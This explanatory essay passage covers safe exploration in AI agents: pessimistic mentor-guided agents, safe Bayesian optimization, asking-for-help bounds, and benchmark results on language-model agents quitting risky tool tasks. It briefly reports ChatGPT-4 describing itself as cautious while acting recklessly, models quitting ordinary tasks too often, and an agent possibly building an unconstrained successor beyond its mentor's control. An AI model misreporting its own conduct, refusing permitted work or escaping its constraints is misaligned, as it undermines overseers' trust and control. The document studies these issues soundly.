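The second change is not quite an uncertainty penalty, because the values of the agent's possible steps can differ even when it knows exactly what each step will do. Beside a predator, for example, one step may lead to capture and another to safety. An alternative that penalized every surprise did not produce waiting, perhaps because it also discouraged surprising moves from danger to safety.

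The modified agent moved more like a mouse, but this does not make it safe in other settings. The researchers had to choose the size of the penalty, and the agent could become reckless if the penalty was too small or overly cautious if it was too large.

They also let ChatGPT-4 steer the simulated mouse in a few trials. The model sent the mouse straight in without waiting, although it wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal". The much more capable models released since may behave differently, but a model's description of its own caution is poor evidence of how it will act.

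Agents can also explore too little. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) tested an agent driven only by curiosity. After it had spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena, a magenta ball appeared. The agent took ten times longer to touch the ball than when the ball had been there from the start, whereas animals in the same study approached a new object sooner if it appeared later. The agent learned from randomly chosen memories, most of them from before the ball appeared. When it replayed new and poorly predicted memories more often, its contact with the ball increased more than sixfold. The agent had been slow to approach because it had learned too little about the ball, whereas wild rats might have avoided it out of wariness.

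### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position, in any environment whose odds a computer could calculate. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment earns almost the maximum reward forever.

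They proved that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the latter incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. The result applies to any other event too, so a disaster for bystanders must also either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause.

The proof starts with an action the agent has stopped trying. Nothing the agent has seen rules out the possibility that one more attempt would bring maximum rewards forever, and in a world where that was true, an agent that never made the attempt would fail. To keep its guarantee, the agent has to keep trying every course of action. If a dangerous one has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

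One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never be sure without trying.

The theorem does not apply to every agent that explores. A Bayes-adaptive planner can decide that further trials are not worth it. In an example from the paper, one action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but it may always yield 0. After the second action fails at step 100, the planner estimates a chance of about 1% that it will ever yield a reward. Trying it again would sacrifice a tenth of the safe action's value, so the planner stops. By stopping, it gives up the guarantee, and it will not find out if the second action starts to yield rewards at step 101.

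### Pessimism with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that avoids untried actions and lets a mentor explore for it. The mentor could be a person or a program that people already trust.

The agent keeps many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It considers the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. This is the maxmin rule from Ellsberg's urns, applied to models of the world. A higher threshold makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose a familiar action earns 0.6 per step for certain. Under a model with 97% probability, a new action earns 0.9 per step, but under another with 3% probability, taking it ends all future reward. With a threshold of 95%, the agent ignores the second model and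 tries the new action, while with a threshold of 99% it includes that model and keeps to the familiar action.

The agent calls on the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan could end in zero reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. As its pessimism approaches 100%, the probability that it never causes an unprecedented event before the mentor does also approaches 100%.

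Designers don't have to describe a disaster in advance for a pessimistic agent to avoid it. For any event that has never happened, the agent can imagine a world just like the real one except that rewards stop forever once the event occurs. The agent's experience fits both worlds equally well. If it is pessimistic enough to keep considering the imagined world, it will not cause the event.

This guarantee requires that the agent's set of models includes the real world, that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount, and that a computer could recognize the event within the limits set for the models. The mentor must also avoid the disaster. The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If the agent initially gives the disaster model a probability of one in a million, designers who want the proof to limit the chance of disaster to 1% must set the agent's pessimism to 99.999999%. The full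 calculation is practical only with very simple sets of models.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to a large negative number, −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from something new and a great deal to lose. If p is the chance that an action leads to −L forever, the action is worth at most

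1 − (L + 1) × p

The mentor takes over when the agent's best option is worth −1 or less. If L is 99, a 2% chance of the worst outcome is enough to trigger this, and if L is 9,999, a 0.02% chance is. The mentor also takes over at random for short periods, so the agent still learns from what the mentor tries. The probability that such a period begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

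Unlike the earlier paper, this one shows how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. But no computer can run the exact agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it cannot tell good novelty from bad. It might be unable to achieve something that no mentor could. It could also build a successor without its constraints, and the mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Searching only where it is safe

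SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, explores only options it estimates to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to robots. Engineers supply at least one setting they know to be safe. The algorithm then tests only settings that fall within the safety limit even on a cautious estimate. Among these, it chooses uncertain settings that might perform best or might show that neighbouring settings are also safe.

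As a simplified example, suppose a robot arm has a safety margin of 6 at speed 20, and engineers assume that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of speed. Every speed up to 23 must then be safe. If the robot tries 22 and measures a margin of 5, the safe range extends to 24.5.

The robot's safety depends on the assumption that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of speed. If it can change by 4, the margin might already be −6 at speed 23. If the engineers cautiously assume a limit of 100, the robot cannot go beyond speed 20.06 and learns almost nothing.

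SafeOpt uses a more abstract measure of how sharply results can vary, but it has the same weakness. In one experiment in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the algorithm aimed for at most a 1% chance of failure, but 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed when the value for this measure was wrong. Too cautious a value can leave the algorithm stuck. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently cannot work out a valid limit on this measure from what they typically know about a machine. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a version that estimates the limit from data, with a proven safety guarantee, so part of the problem may be solvable.

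### Asking before acting

An agent with no known safe options can ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, modelled an agent that tries to avoid catastrophe in every round. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe completely. But as the number of rounds grows, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds, provided that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

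*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that also try to earn rewards. When such an agent considers an action, it checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor for help if not. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its general strategy.

The number of requests can still be enormous. The proven limit grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

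| Features | Requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

These are upper limits, and the researchers expect that giving the agent a set of examples at the start would reduce them. A harder problem is that the agent must measure perfectly how similar two situations are. If it mistakes a new danger for something familiar, it won't ask the mentor. The mentor must also be available, and some decisions cannot wait.

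### Language models that can stop

Many companies now let language models use email, bank accounts and other tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's mistake may be a false statement that someone can correct, but a model with tools may delete a record or send a payment by mistake. An early mistake can also limit every later attempt to repair the damage.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether language models would stop when a task was risky or unclear. In one example, a user asks the model to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but the model cannot be sure which person the user means. The researchers ran 144 simulated tasks, first without an option to quit and then with instructions to quit if the model needed more information or could not rule out harm. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated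 safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows half of the twelve systems:

| Model | Safety before | Safety with instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.15 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.89 | 1.32 | −0.13 | 35% |
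| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |

The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3 32B with and without extended reasoning. Across all twelve, the instructions raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models have a "compulsion to act".

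The small loss of helpfulness in these tests is weak evidence that the loss would be small in ordinary work. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of simulations that other researchers had built to provoke mistakes. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness even without quitting, so quitting could not lower their scores much. In ordinary work, a model that quit whenever it could not rule out harm might quit constantly.

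The experiment also doesn't show whether language models avoid ambiguity the way people do. To find out, researchers would have to offer them a choice between known and unknown odds, as Ellsberg did. The experiment doesn't test directed exploration either, because quitting ended the task. A model that first looked up Alice Smith's full name would be exploring usefully.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this as a choice between acting, observing and asking, which depends on the resources another observation would use, whether it would help and whether the agent could undo a mistake. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it has found the right file to delete, and asking the user would take $5 worth of time. If a wrong deletion would cost $10,000, the expected loss from deleting without asking is $100, so the model should ask. If the user could restore the file for $1, the expected loss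 is one cent, so the model should delete the file without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of tests for such decisions, likewise requires models to seek explicit confirmation before an irreversible step with serious consequences.

### What caution costs

*SIGMA* (2026) quotes a specification of how a language model should behave. According to the specification, a model that might cause irreversible harm should accept a worse average result in exchange for less variation, because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited". This is often true, but not for a patient who dies while waiting for a better drug.

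Rigter (2022) warns in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that planning for the worst case can worsen results in the great majority of cases to improve them in a very unlikely one. Caution can also keep an agent in the pessimist's trap, and a mentor helps only if willing to try new things.

Suppose a hospital's standard treatment saves 80% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to save 70% or 95%. The hospital will treat 1,000 patients. A planner that assumes the worst would never use the new treatment. If the hospital instead gives it to the first 100 patients and then keeps whichever treatment works better, it loses 10 lives on average if the new treatment is worse and saves 150 extra lives if it is better. The trial therefore saves 70 extra lives on average.

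A death in this trial is irreversible, so a rule against every irreversible step would forbid the trial. But the hospital can stop after 100 patients, and 900 others benefit from what it has learned. If the first use of the treatment could start an epidemic, stopping afterwards would not help.

Engineers can avoid part of this dilemma by letting agents explore in simulations, where mistakes do no lasting damage. Plaut and colleagues expect that a sufficiently general agent will still meet real-world situations that its training did not cover. The agent would need to recognize that such a situation is new before it acts, and methods for doing this are still unreliable.
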